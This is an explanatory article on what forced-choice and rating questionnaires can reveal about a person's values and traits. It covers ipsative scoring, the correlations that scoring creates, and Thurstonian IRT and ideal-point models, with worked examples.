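# What forced-choice questions can and cannot reveal about a person's values

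## Choosing, rating and three meanings of "how strongly"

In a forced-choice question, a person chooses between two or more statements or puts them in order. In a rating question, the person scores one statement at a time, for example from 1 to 5 (a Likert scale). Psychologists use both to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as how conscientious people are or how much they care about security. Ratings are still by far the most popular way to measure personality, as Bürkner notes in *On the Information Obtainable from Comparative Judgments* (2022). Forced choice also has a long history, mostly in personality tests for job applicants and to a lesser extent in surveys of values. More recently, AI developers have started collecting people's choices to decide how AI systems should behave.

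There are two disputes about the forced-choice format. The first is whether choices can show how strongly people hold a value, or only which values they put first. The second is whether it is harder to answer strategically when choosing than when rating. Answering strategically means misreporting to get a better outcome, such as a job offer.

### Ten values and five ways to ask about them

Much of the research on values uses a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations and guide people's lives. The theory distinguishes ten values. The table lists the goal of each in shortened form, based on Schwartz's *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (2021).

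| Value | Goal |
|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself |
| Achievement | Personal success by social standards |
| Power | Control over people and resources |
| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self |
| Conformity | Restraint from acts that upset others or break social norms |
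| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to |
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature |

Schwartz arranges the ten values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other. Freedom belongs to self-direction, which lies across from security, conformity and tradition, so a person who has to choose between freedom and security is choosing between values that often conflict.

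The European Social Survey, which has interviewed people across Europe every two years since 2002, measures these values with 21 short descriptions of imaginary people. For each one the respondent answers the question "How much like you is this person?" Four of the descriptions, cut down and reworded, will do to show the different formats:

- Security: living in secure surroundings is important to her.
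- Freedom: making her own decisions is important to her.
- Helping: caring for the people around her is important to her.
- Tradition: following her family's customs is important to her.

Psychologists call the set of statements in one forced-choice question a block. Here is how one person might answer in each format.

| Format | What the person does | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rating question | Scores each statement alone, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me) | Security 6, freedom 5, helping 5, tradition 3 |
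| Pair | Picks one of two statements | Security over freedom |
| Full ranking | Puts the whole block in order | Security, freedom, helping, tradition |
| Most-and-least | Picks the best and the worst fit | Most: security; least: tradition |
| Graded pair | Picks one of two and marks how much better it fits | Security fits slightly better than freedom |

The formats yield different amounts of information. A block of *n* statements contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so four statements make six pairs, and a full ranking gives the order within all of them. The most-and-least answer gives the order within five and leaves open whether freedom or helping came higher. The person rated those two equally, but the ranking required them to put one ahead of the other, perhaps at random.

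A graded pair also shows roughly how large the preference is. *Personality Assessment, Forced-Choice*, an encyclopedia article by the psychologist Anna Brown, describes a format that goes further, in which the person divides 100 points among the statements. If one statement gets 40 points and another gets 10, the preference for the first is four times as strong. But everyone has the same 100 points, so someone who cares deeply about all four statements cannot give out more than someone who cares about none of them.

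### Profile, level and zero point

"Security matters a great deal to Ana" could mean that she puts it above her other values, that she cares about it more than most people do, or that she is far from indifferent to it and would give up a good deal to have it. These are separate facts about her. A person's *profile* is the pattern of their values relative to one another. Their *level* is how strong their values are overall compared with other people's. The *zero point* is the point on a scale where a person is indifferent to something.

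Level is easily confused with distance from the zero point because psychologists usually report normative scores, which allow people to be compared with each other. To get these scores, they typically measure many people and express each person's result as a distance from the average, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread).

Comparing an answer with the average can change how strong it looks, as figures from the European Social Survey show. GESIS, a German social science institute, gives averages from the 2012 round, which covered 29 countries. On the six-point scale, living in secure surroundings averaged 4.77, with a standard deviation of 1.18, and being rich averaged 3.10, with a standard deviation of 1.40. A person who answers "somewhat like me" to both, which counts as 4, is 0.65 standard deviations below the average on secure surroundings and 0.64 above it on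 being rich. The score on security is below average because most people claim a closer resemblance to someone who cares about safety, not because this person is indifferent to it.

Blanton and Jaccard (2006), in *Arbitrary Metrics in Psychology*, argue that such scores in general give a person's standing relative to others but not their absolute standing. They also warn against treating the middle of a rating scale as the zero point. In a made-up example, two questionnaires on marital satisfaction both run from 0 to 6. The same person scores 0 on one and 2 on the other because the questions differ in how much dissatisfaction it takes to score 0, so neither score shows how unhappy the marriage is.

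Finding the zero point takes evidence from outside the scale. Blanton and Jaccard imagine people who rate two music CDs and then choose one to take home. If a difference of zero between the ratings means indifference, people with that score should pick each CD about half the time. If they don't, indifference lies somewhere else on the scale.

Another approach is to label the zero point in the question. In an older survey by Schwartz, respondents rate values on a scale where 7 means "of supreme importance", 0 means "not at all important" and −1 means "opposed to my values". This is better than an unlabelled midpoint, although people do not all read verbal labels in the same way. Plain comparisons have no such label. *Comparative judgments as an alternative to ratings* (2004) points out that a person's preference for one thing over another does not show whether they find either attractive.

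### Ana and Ben

Suppose Ana and Ben rate three values from 0 to 10.

| | Security | Freedom | Tradition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Ben | 5 | 4 | 3 |

If these numbers accurately measure what they feel, Ana cares more about each of the three values than Ben does. They would still give identical answers to a pair, a full ranking or a most-and-least question, because both rank security first, freedom second and tradition last. A graded pair comparing security and freedom wouldn't distinguish them either, because both put security one point above freedom.

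Suppose that a person picks value *i* over value *k* whenever *s*ᵢ − *s*ₖ is above zero, where *s* is the felt strength of a value. Adding the same amount *c* to every strength doesn't change the difference: (*s*ᵢ + *c*) − (*s*ₖ + *c*) = *s*ᵢ − *s*ₖ. Each of Ana's strengths is 4 higher than Ben's, so the two make the same choices. More questions of the same kind about the same three values would not distinguish them.

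Ana's and Ben's ratings do differ, but they show who cares more about freedom only if both use the numbers in the same way. Ben may care about freedom exactly as much as Ana does and just give high scores less often. Schwartz's claim in the *Repository* that ranking gives the relative importance of values and rating their absolute importance depends on the same assumption.

Schwartz (2003) explains the choice of the survey's questions in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, and reports that some respondents rate most values as highly important, some keep to the middle of the scale, and others give high ratings to only a few. He recommends correcting for these differences. One way is to subtract each person's average from their ratings. Ana's average is 8 and Ben's is 4, so both get +1 for security, 0 for freedom and −1 for tradition. After the correction, their ratings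 contain the same information as a graded comparison.

The correction removes an error if Ben is merely sparing with high numbers, but it removes a fact about him if he really cares less. We cannot tell which from the ratings alone. Schwartz defends the correction by arguing that people act on trade-offs between values, so the importance of each value relative to the others is what counts. Going to church, for example, may serve tradition at the expense of hedonism. This is a good argument when the aim is to predict what a person will do when their own values conflict, but a weaker one when the question is how much Ben would sacrifice for freedom compared with Ana.

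Several habits affect how people rate statements. Some people use low or high numbers throughout, some agree with whatever they read (acquiescence), and others favour or avoid the ends of the scale. Kreitchmann, Abad and colleagues (2019), in *Controlling for Response Biases in Self-Report Scales*, warn that ignoring these habits can make an assessment less fair as well as less accurate. Ratings also leave little room to tell values apart, because nearly everyone approves of them. Respondents tend to rate most values between "somewhat important" and "very important", according to *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*.

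Forced choice prevents all of these habits, because nobody can agree with everything, or give everything a 5, when they have to pick one statement over another. But a habit of giving high scores looks the same in ratings as a genuinely high level of the values being rated, and simple comparisons between values remove both.

### What testers mean by trait, keying and reliability

A *trait* is a quality that a test is meant to measure. The word usually refers to features of personality such as conscientiousness, but the importance a person gives to security can also count as a trait.

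*Keying* is the direction in which a statement points. "I pay attention to details" is positively keyed for conscientiousness, because agreement indicates more of it, and "I miss important details" is negatively keyed. Keying matters a good deal for Ana and Ben if a block contains one statement of each kind, such as "living in secure surroundings is important to her" and "her family's customs mean little to her". A person who cares strongly about both security and tradition will pick the first statement. A person who cares little about either may well pick the second. This choice therefore carries some information about level, unlike the earlier choice between two positively keyed statements. *Why Forced-Choice and Likert Items Provide the Same Information on Personality* (Bäckström and Björklund, 2023) relies on such mixed-keyed blocks in its simulations, and much of the modern debate is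 about how well statistical models can exploit them.

*Reliability* is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. The rest is noise. For the European Social Survey's ten values, GESIS estimates that reliability ranges from 0.40 for tradition to 0.72 for achievement, so by this estimate more than half of the variation in tradition scores is noise. The figures are low partly because the survey asks only two questions about most values, and its designers chose questions that cover different sides of a value rather than near repeats.

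*Social desirability* is the pull towards answers that look good. It can occur without deceit, since people can hold flattering beliefs about themselves. *Faking* is deliberately distorting one's answers to impress whoever reads the result. Frick (2021), in *Modeling Faking in the Multidimensional Forced-Choice Format*, describes faking as motivated behaviour that depends on both the person and the situation, and distinguishes it from careless answering and from habits such as acquiescence. Frick cites estimates that trait scores on rating scales rise by 0.1 to 0.6 standard deviations when something is at stake.

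On a rating scale, an applicant can give top marks both to "I pay attention to details" and to "I have a good word for everyone". A forced-choice question makes the applicant put one of them first, and if both look equally good to an employer, neither is the obvious one to fake. Test designers therefore try to put equally attractive statements in the same block, which is called desirability matching. The matching fails if they pair attention to detail with "I change my mood a lot", because any applicant can tell which to choose.

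### Why most of the evidence comes from hiring

Hiring raises both disputes. An employer wants to know which of two applicants is more conscientious, and a test that shows only that each is more conscientious than sociable is of little use. Test designers have therefore had to ask whether choices can reveal the level of a trait. Applicants also have an obvious reason to fake their answers, because they want the job. That reason is much weaker in an ordinary survey of values, and Schwartz cites findings from Finland and Israel that people who tend to present themselves in a good light do not rate values as more important than other people do.

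Research on hiring helps less with the zero point, because an employer can choose between two applicants using normative scores alone. It also isn't clear what indifference would mean for a trait like conscientiousness. Indifference has a clearer meaning for values. A person who ranks tradition last may oppose it, or may like it but care more about other things.

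## What is lost when choices are simply counted

Test makers have traditionally scored forced-choice tests by counting. In a block of three positively keyed statements, one each for security, freedom and tradition, the statement a person ranks first earns 2 points for its value, the second earns 1 and the last earns 0. Each statement gets one point for every statement ranked below it. Everyone therefore receives 3 points per block, however they rank the statements.

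Suppose Ana and Cara each answer four such blocks, and Cara cares less than Ana about all three values. The wording changes from block to block, so neither woman gives the same ranking every time.

| | Ana: security | Ana: freedom | Ana: tradition | Cara: security | Cara: freedom | Cara: tradition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt strength | 9 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Block 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
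| Block 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Block 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Block 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 7 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 7 |

Both women end up with 12 points. They tie on freedom, although Ana feels much more strongly about it. On tradition, Cara scores 7 and Ana scores 1, although Ana cares slightly more about that too, so anyone who used these scores to find the more traditional of the two would pick the wrong person.

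In 1944, the psychologist Raymond Cattell named such scores *ipsative*, from the Latin *ipse*, "himself". *An Analytical and Empirical Examination of Some Properties of Ipsative Measures* (Clemans, 1966) defines a set of scores as ipsative if they add up to the same total for every person. Here everyone averages 4 points across the three values, so nobody can score above 4 on all three or below 4 on all three.

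Some test makers knew this long before the term existed. Clemans quotes the 1931 manual of *A Study of Values*, a test by Gordon Allport and Philip Vernon that compares six kinds of value: theoretical, economic, aesthetic, social, political and religious. The manual warns that an apathetic person's highest value may be weaker than the lowest value of someone who holds all six strongly.

Comparisons between groups have the same problem. *How IRT Can Solve Problems of Ipsative Data in Forced-Choice Questionnaires* (Brown and Maydeu-Olivares, 2012) repeats an example from a 1970 critique by Hicks. A group of scientists may have a low average on the aesthetic scale simply because their theoretical scores are so high, so the low average doesn't show that they care less about beauty than other people do. Johnson, Wood and Blinkhorn (1988) and Closs (1996) concluded more generally that comparing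 people on ipsative scores is meaningless.

### Correlations that the scoring creates

A fixed total also affects how the scales relate to each other. Two scales have a positive covariance if people who score high on one tend to score high on the other, and a negative covariance if they tend to score low on it. A correlation is a covariance rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

The variance of a total equals the sum of the variances of its parts plus all the covariances between them. An ipsative total is the same for everyone, so its variance is zero. If there are *k* scales, each with variance *v*, and the average covariance between two scales is *c*, then

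*kv* + *k*(*k* − 1)*c* = 0

and therefore *c* = −*v*/(*k* − 1). Dividing by *v* gives the average correlation, −1/(*k* − 1).

| Number of scales | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| 2 | −1.00 |
| 3 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.25 |
| 10 | −0.11 |
| 30 | −0.03 |

These averages hold regardless of how the traits are actually related. Clemans studied ordinary scores that become ipsative when the researcher shifts each person's scores up or down until everyone has the same total. Schwartz's correction for ratings does this by subtracting each person's average. If five traits all correlate with each other at 0.6, every pair correlates at −0.25 after the shift. Five unrelated traits also end up at −0.25.

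Clemans found that 13 of the 15 correlations between the six scales in a later manual of *A Study of Values* were negative among men, and 11 were negative among women. With six scales, the scoring alone produces an average correlation of about −0.20, so these results don't show that most of the values conflict. Clemans warns against trusting even the sign of such a correlation. Likewise, when ratings of Schwartz's ten values have been adjusted with his correction, a slightly negative correlation between two of them is no evidence that they conflict.

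The fixed total of ipsative scores interferes with *factor analysis*, which looks for scales that rise and fall together and infers a smaller number of underlying traits. Each person's last score can be calculated from the others, so the most common version of the technique (maximum likelihood) cannot run. Other versions run, but Dunlap and Cornwell (1994), in *Factor-Analysis of Ipsative Measures*, show that the fixed total by itself produces *k* − 1 spurious factors from *k* scales, each setting some traits against others, and they advise against factoring such data.

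### Predicting grades from ipsative scores

Employers mostly care how well a test predicts something outside it, such as job performance. Because the total score is the same for everyone, it has zero covariance with any outside measure, so the scales' covariances with that measure must add up to zero. If higher scores on some scales predict better performance, higher scores on others must predict worse performance.

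Clemans worked through an example with 129 students who entered the University of Washington in 1953. Each had taken six tests of ability and knowledge. Clemans compared first their ordinary scores and then the ipsative versions with their average grades over two years.

| Test | Correlation with grades, ordinary scores | Correlation with grades, ipsative scores |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.49 | 0.23 |
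| Mechanical knowledge | −0.02 | −0.37 |
| Spelling | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| Mathematics | 0.31 | −0.02 |
| Social studies | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 0.31 | −0.02 |

Mechanical knowledge was almost unrelated to grades, but ipsative scoring makes it look like a handicap and makes mathematics look useless. The best weighted combination of all six ordinary scores correlated with grades at 0.59. The best combination of ipsative scores correlated at 0.47, which was lower than the correlation for the ordinary vocabulary score alone.

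Clemans also worked out when this loss disappears. If the weights that best predict an outcome from the ordinary scores add up to zero, the ipsative scores, whose total is fixed, predict it just as well. This happens when the outcome depends only on differences between a person's scores. Grades also depend on the overall level, because a student who is good at everything tends to do well. Going to church might be closer to meeting the condition, if it depends on how far tradition outweighs hedonism. Schwartz argues that people act on trade-offs between values, which implies that ipsative scores can predict much of behaviour nearly as well as ordinary scores can.

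### Reliability

Testers often estimate reliability from how consistently people respond to different statements about the same trait. In the first table, Ana's points for freedom are inconsistent (1, 1, 2, 0). Her points can vary like this even if her feelings about freedom stay the same, because the points a freedom statement gets also depend on how strong the statements next to it are.

The usual formulas also assume that a random error on one statement has no effect on the others, but in a ranking, a statement that moves up by mistake always pushes another one down. Researchers disagree about the direction of the resulting bias. According to Brown and Maydeu-Olivares, Baron (1996) argued that the standard estimate is too low for tests with many scales, while Johnson, Wood and Blinkhorn thought that ipsative tests appear more reliable than they are.

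### The case for tests with many scales

Defenders of ipsative tests accepted the arithmetic but thought it mattered little in long tests. Saville and Willson (1991) concluded that ipsative scales were as valid as normative ones and that factor analysis of them was sound. Baron (1996) and Bartram (1996) pointed out that the forced negative correlation almost vanishes with 30 scales.

Some of this defence came from people connected with the tests. Bartram later became research director at SHL, which published the Occupational Personality Questionnaire. The questionnaire's forced-choice version covered 32 traits in 104 blocks of four statements. Anna Brown also worked at SHL while writing her doctoral thesis, *How Item Response Theory can solve problems of ipsative data* (2010), which sets out both sides of the debate.

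According to the thesis, Baron's main argument concerns people who are high on every trait or low on every trait, because ipsative scores misrepresent them most. If 30 traits are largely independent, fewer than one person in 100 million will be above average on all of them or below average on all of them. With five independent traits, the chance is 1 in 16, the same as getting all heads or all tails in five coin tosses, so such people are too common to ignore.

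But people do not have to be high on everything for the scores to mislead. What an ipsative score loses is the person's average across all the traits, and that average varies a good deal between people if the traits tend to go together. Clemans gives a formula for the correlation between an ordinary score and its ipsative version. If there are *k* traits and every pair correlates at *a*, it is the square root of (*k* − 1)(1 − *a*)/*k*. Some values:

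| Number of traits | Unrelated traits (*a* = 0) | *a* = 0.3 | *a* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| 30 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.70 |

With 30 unrelated traits, ipsative scores put people in nearly the same order as ordinary scores. But if the traits correlate at 0.5, measuring 30 of them instead of 5 helps only a little, and no number of traits would raise the correlation between the two kinds of score above 0.71. The defence therefore depends at least as much on the traits being nearly unrelated as on their number. The formula also accounts only for the loss of each person's average, not for any noise the choices add, which is one reason researchers later turned to simulations of tests with 30 traits.

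The claim about factor analysis held up less well. In *On the Questionable Soundness of Factoring Ipsative Data*, Cornwell and Dunlap (1994) replied to Saville and Willson that ipsative scales can correlate highly with their normative counterparts and still produce factors unrelated to those from the normative scores. A test can therefore be good enough for ranking applicants on one trait and still be misleading about how the traits are related.

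A better argument for the defenders is that actual ratings may fall well short of the ideal ordinary scores assumed in these proofs. Clemans describes a 1960 comparison in which Talbott predicted ten outcomes using both the Edwards Personal Preference Schedule, a forced-choice test, and rating scales Wright had written for the same traits. The forced-choice test did better on eight of the ten. Clemans took this to show how hard some traits are to measure directly. The proofs were still correct, but they compare ipsative scores with the same scores before the loss, and Wright's ratings evidently had problems of their own.

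### Partly ipsative scores

Negatively keyed statements can allow the otherwise fixed total to vary. Suppose a block contains a positive statement about security, a positive one about freedom, and "her family's customs mean little to her". The tester reverses the points for the statement about customs, so ranking it first earns 0 points for tradition and ranking it last earns 2.

Ana ranks the reverse-worded tradition statement last. She gets 2 points for security, 1 for freedom and 2 for tradition, a total of 5. Dev, who cares little about any of the three values, ranks that statement first and security second, so his total is 1. The totals now differ, and Ana, who cares more about the three values overall, has the higher one.

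The score is still a poor measure of how strongly a person holds a value. Someone who cares passionately about security and freedom but rejects tradition might give the same ranking as Dev and get the same single point. Brown calls such scores partially ipsative and says that they reduce the problems without removing them. Chawota, Speer and colleagues (2026) found in *It's All Relative* that most real forced-choice personality tests are partially ipsative. *Can High-Dimensional Questionnaires Resolve the Ipsativity Issue of Forced-Choice Response Formats?* reports no consensus on how to count negatively keyed statements.

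A total that varies between people does not always contain new information. If a tester leaves out the tradition scores in the first table, Ana's total becomes 11 and Cara's becomes 5. The tester learns nothing about their levels from this, because the tradition score is always 12 minus the new total. Clemans makes the same point about using *A Study of Values* to choose candidates for the ministry. Even if the religious scale were the best single predictor of success, a researcher could drop it and predict just as well from the other five.

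### One person's order of priorities

Counted scores are more useful for describing one person than for comparing people. Brown recommends them for personal development, feedback and counselling, where the aim is to see which traits or values stand out within one person. Hontangas, in *Traditional scores versus IRT estimates on forced-choice tests*, likewise notes that researchers consider counted scores suitable for counselling but not for choosing between job applicants.

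Even this use requires care, because the order depends partly on the statements. If the security statements are mild ("she likes to feel safe") and the tradition statements demanding ("she follows every custom of her family"), most people will put security first. Clemans recommends checking whether all the scales have the same average in a reference group and, if they don't, subtracting each scale's average from the scores on that scale. Ana's adjusted score would then show whether she favours security more than people usually do, not whether she puts it above tradition. If people vary more on some of the underlying traits than on others, no later adjustment can repair the scores.

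*Scoring Methods for Ordinal Multidimensional Forced-Choice Items* goes further. It argues that adding up points from such blocks produces uninterpretable scores, and proposes methods that preserve rank order instead. To see how adding can mislead, suppose a person ranks freedom first, security second and tradition third in three blocks, and security first, tradition second and freedom third in two more. With two points for first place and one for second, freedom gets 6 points and security 7, so security comes out on top, although the person preferred freedom to security in three of the five blocks.

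A tester can guard against this by looking at the choices as well as the totals. The gap between Ana's 7 points for security and her 1 for tradition reflects a consistent preference, because she ranked security above tradition in all four blocks.

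## What a statistical model of choice can recover

Counting how often a person picks a statement gives every pick equal weight, whatever the alternative was. Yet ranking "she follows every custom of her family" above "she likes to feel safe" is better evidence of a love of tradition than ranking it above a statement hardly anyone would pick. To use such differences, a tester needs a model of how people's values lead to their choices.

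The psychologist Louis Thurstone had worked out a statistical model of choice by 1927. In his 1952 talk *The Measurement of Value*, he illustrates it with samples of handwriting. A person's impression of how good a sample is varies a little from one look to the next. If the person compares two samples of similar quality many times, each will win about half the time, while a much better sample will win nearly every time. Thurstone used the share of wins to estimate how far apart the samples were in quality. The person never has to describe the quality in words, which Thurstone thought an advantage because people differ so much in their use of superlatives.

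Thurstone mostly measured the things people compare, but Brown and Maydeu-Olivares (2011) used the same idea in *Item Response Modeling of Forced-Choice Questionnaires* to measure the people making the comparisons. Their model is called Thurstonian IRT, after item response theory (IRT), a family of models that infer a trait from the pattern of a person's answers.

### From felt strength to choice

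In this model, every statement has a felt strength for every person:

*t* = *μ* + *λη* + *ε*

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *t* | Felt strength of the statement for this person |
| *μ* | Mean felt strength of the statement in the population |
| *λ* | Loading: how much *t* rises when the trait rises by one standard deviation |
| *η* | The person's trait, in standard deviations above or below the population average |
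| *ε* | Error: everything else that makes the statement appeal more or less to this person |
| *ψ*² | Uniqueness: the variance of *ε* |

If a statement about security has a loading of 0.8, someone one standard deviation above average on security will typically feel it 0.8 more strongly than the average person. Loadings are positive for positively keyed statements and negative for negatively keyed ones.

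The person chooses whichever statement has the higher *t*. A ranking breaks down into pairs, each coded 1 if the first statement ranked higher and 0 if it ranked lower. The six pairs in a block of four could be coded in 64 ways, but only 24 of these can occur because four statements can be ordered in only 24 ways.

Now take statement *i*, which measures trait 1, and statement *k*, which measures trait 2. The difference between their felt strengths is

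*t*ᵢ − *t*ₖ = (*μ*ᵢ − *μ*ₖ) + *λ*ᵢ*η*₁ − *λ*ₖ*η*₂ + (*ε*ᵢ − *ε*ₖ)

The two errors are independent and normally distributed, so the variance of their difference is *ψ*ᵢ² + *ψ*ₖ². The probability that the person chooses *i* is the probability that the whole difference is above zero:

P(*i* over *k*) = Φ((−*γ* + *λ*ᵢ*η*₁ − *λ*ₖ*η*₂) / √(*ψ*ᵢ² + *ψ*ₖ²))

Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. It equals 0.50 at 0, 0.84 at 1 and 0.98 at 2. The threshold *γ* is *μ*ₖ − *μ*ᵢ, the advantage that statement *k* has over statement *i* in the population.

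The threshold accounts for the difference between mild and demanding statements. If it favors "she likes to feel safe" over "she follows every custom of her family" by 1, and both statements have loadings of 0.8 and uniquenesses of 0.36, an average person will choose the custom statement only about 12% of the time. Someone who chooses it probably cares more than average about tradition, less than average about security, or both.

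A tester fits the model in two stages. The first uses many people's answers to estimate the thresholds, loadings and uniquenesses. The loadings depend on which choices go together, so if people who pick one security statement also tend to pick the others, those statements have high loadings. The second stage finds the trait values that best explain each person's own choices. In this stage, Brown and Maydeu-Olivares take a shortcut by treating all the pairs as independent. The pairs within a block of three are not independent, because the error on the security statement affects both its comparison with freedom and its comparison with tradition. An earlier study of single rankings had found that ignoring this dependence had a negligible effect on people's scores.

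### Three pairs of statements

Suppose Ana is one standard deviation above average on both security and freedom, Ben is one below on both, and Eva is one above on security and one below on freedom. Each chooses between a statement about security and one about freedom. The threshold is 0, and each uniqueness is 1 − *λ*², so every statement has a total variance of 1.

| Loadings (security, freedom) | Ana picks security | Ben picks security | Eva picks security |
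|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.95 |
| 0.8 and −0.8 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.50 |

In the first pair, the numerator is 0.8 × (*η*₁ − *η*₂), which is zero for both Ana and Ben, so under the model they each choose at random. Eva is easy to recognise because this pair measures the difference between the two traits.

In the third pair, the freedom statement is negatively keyed, for example "she is happy to let others decide for her". The formula subtracts the freedom term, whose loading is negative, so the top of the fraction becomes 0.8 × (*η*₁ + *η*₂) and the pair measures the sum of the traits. Ana nearly always picks security and Ben nearly always picks the other statement, while Eva's high and low scores cancel out.

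The second pair contains a little of both. Ana leans towards the security statement because it is more closely tied to its trait, so being above average adds more to its felt strength. For Ben, being below average takes more away from it. But a single choice is weak evidence. If a tester initially thought a respondent was equally likely to be Ana or Ben, one choice of the security statement would raise the odds of Ana to about 1.7 to 1, compared with more than 30 to 1 in the third pair. It would take seven independent choices of the weaker kind, all pointing the same way, to match one of the stronger kind.

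One pair with unequal loadings also cannot separate a high level from a mild preference for security. The tester needs at least one more pair, say with loadings of 0.6 for security and 0.9 for freedom. Call the differences in felt strength, leaving out the errors, *x* and *y*:

*x* = 0.9*η*₁ − 0.6*η*₂

*y* = 0.6*η*₁ − 0.9*η*₂

Adding them gives *x* + *y* = 1.5(*η*₁ − *η*₂), and subtracting them gives *x* − *y* = 0.3(*η*₁ + *η*₂). The two pairs together therefore contain information about both the profile and the level, but a change in the level has only a fifth of the effect of an equal change in the profile.

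Brown and Maydeu-Olivares show that pairs of positively keyed statements provide more information when the traits they compare are negatively correlated than when they are positively correlated. If those who value security also tend to value freedom, people differ mostly in how much they value both, which these pairs measure worst. Pairing a positively keyed statement with a negatively keyed one would help, but it is hard to match the two on desirability because the negatively keyed one usually looks worse.

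### When choices determine the level

As shown earlier, adding the same amount to every felt strength leaves every choice unchanged. Brown (2016), in *Item Response Models for Forced-Choice Questionnaires*, accepts this but points out that testers are interested in felt strengths only as a way to measure people's traits. Raising all of a person's traits by the same amount usually changes the felt strengths by different amounts, because the loadings differ.

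Brown turns this into a condition on the test as a whole. The loadings form a matrix with one row for each pair and one column for each trait. The row for security against freedom has the security loading in the first column, the negative of the freedom loading in the second, and zeros elsewhere. The choices determine what Brown calls the scale origin of every trait if the matrix has *full rank*, which means that no column is a weighted sum of the others. Any change in a person's traits then changes at least one choice probability.

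Here is Brown's example of a test that meets the condition, with the three values from earlier filled in as the traits:

| | Security | Freedom | Tradition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Block 2 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Block 3 | 1 | 0.7 | 2.5 |

If all three traits rise by one standard deviation, each statement in block 1 gains 1, so nothing changes there. In block 2 the freedom statement gains 1.2 and the tradition statement only 0.5, so freedom becomes more likely to come first and tradition more likely to come last. In block 3 the tradition statement gains the most.

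The condition fails if the loadings are equal within every block, even if they differ between blocks. It also fails if all the statements for a trait have the same loading. Suppose every security statement has a loading of 0.9, every freedom statement 0.6 and every tradition statement 0.3. A person whose security rises by 2, freedom by 3 and tradition by 6 would feel every statement 1.8 more strongly, so they would make the same choices as before. Mixed keying avoids both failures as long as the pattern of positive and negative statements varies between blocks.

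Comparing two statements about the same trait can also determine a person's level of that trait. The difference in felt strength then depends on (*λ*ᵢ − *λ*ₖ)*η*, so the choice is informative unless the loadings are equal. It is most informative when one loading is strongly positive and the other strongly negative. Stark, Chernyshenko and Drasgow recommended in 2005 including a few such pairs in every test to fix the scale. Brown argues that these pairs are unnecessary if the other blocks meet the condition.

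This is a sound answer to the claim that choices can never reveal a level, but the condition is easy to meet. A test can meet it with loadings that are only slightly unequal within blocks, and its choices may then contain even less information about level than choices from the pair with loadings of 0.9 and 0.6. Bürkner, Schulte and Holling (2019), in *On the Statistical and Practical Limitations of Thurstonian IRT Models*, examine how well the model does in practice, which researchers study mainly through simulations.

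### Statements that appeal most to people in the middle

Thurstonian IRT assumes that as a trait increases, a person's sense that a statement describes them either keeps rising or keeps falling. Psychologists call this a *dominance* model. It suits "I keep my paperwork in order" but not "My attention to detail is about average", which describes very careful and very careless people equally badly.

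In an *ideal-point* model, each statement has a location on the trait, and it appeals most to people at that location. Thurstone's example was the statement that firearms should not be in private hands. It appeals most to people with the degree of militarism it expresses, and less to people who are more pacifist or more militarist.

Stark, Chernyshenko and Drasgow built the best-known ideal-point model for pairs, the Multi-Unidimensional Pairwise-Preference model or MUPP. It uses a rule that David Andrich proposed in 1989. The person considers each statement separately and either accepts or rejects it. If they accept one and reject the other, they choose the one they accepted. If they accept both or reject both, they think again until only one is left. When *P*ᵢ and *P*ₖ are the probabilities of accepting each statement,

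P(*i* over *k*) = *P*ᵢ(1 − *P*ₖ) / (*P*ᵢ(1 − *P*ₖ) + (1 − *P*ᵢ)*P*ₖ)

Someone who would accept two statements with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 chooses the first 69% of the time. So does someone who would accept them with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1. In this model too, then, we can't tell from a single comparison whether a person would probably accept both statements or reject both.

If acceptance follows a logistic curve, Andrich's rule reduces to the simpler Bradley–Terry model, which AI developers use to turn people's choices between answers into scores. The choice probabilities it predicts are within about 0.02 of those from the simplest version of Thurstone's model.

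As in the dominance model, the level has to come from differences between blocks. For a simple ideal-point model, Brown requires the statements for each trait to have different locations. The two statements within a pair may share a location, for instance both at 1 in one pair and both at −1 in another. But such pairs don't separate Ana, who is equally high on security and freedom, from Ben, because each of them is equally far from both statements in every pair. A pair with a security statement at 1 and a freedom statement at −1 does separate them, because Ana is nearer to the security statement and Ben to the freedom statement.

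Supporters of dominance models and ideal-point models have argued about which is better. Brown concludes that neither is superior for forced-choice measurement, and that the choice between them should depend on the kind of statements in the test. When two statements measure the same trait equally well, a dominance model and a common form of ideal-point model predict identical choices, so the data cannot show which model is better.

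When Brown's article appeared, however, nobody had yet estimated the parameters of statements in a multidimensional ideal-point model from forced choices. Testers first ran a trial in which people responded to the statements one at a time, then treated the resulting parameters as known. The habits that distort single-statement answers could therefore affect the results through the people in the trial, though not through the applicants.

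### What the recovered level rests on

Brown and Maydeu-Olivares set the mean of every trait to zero and its variance to one, so the scale origin that Brown's condition secures is the population mean, not the point at which a person is indifferent. Someone who scores 0 on security cares about it as much as the average member of the population.

The model would also miss a change that affected everybody. If the whole population came to care more about security, the mean felt strength of each security statement would rise. A tester who refitted the model would get new thresholds, but the average person would still score 0. To detect the change, the tester would have to keep the old thresholds and loadings and assume that the statements still worked the same way.

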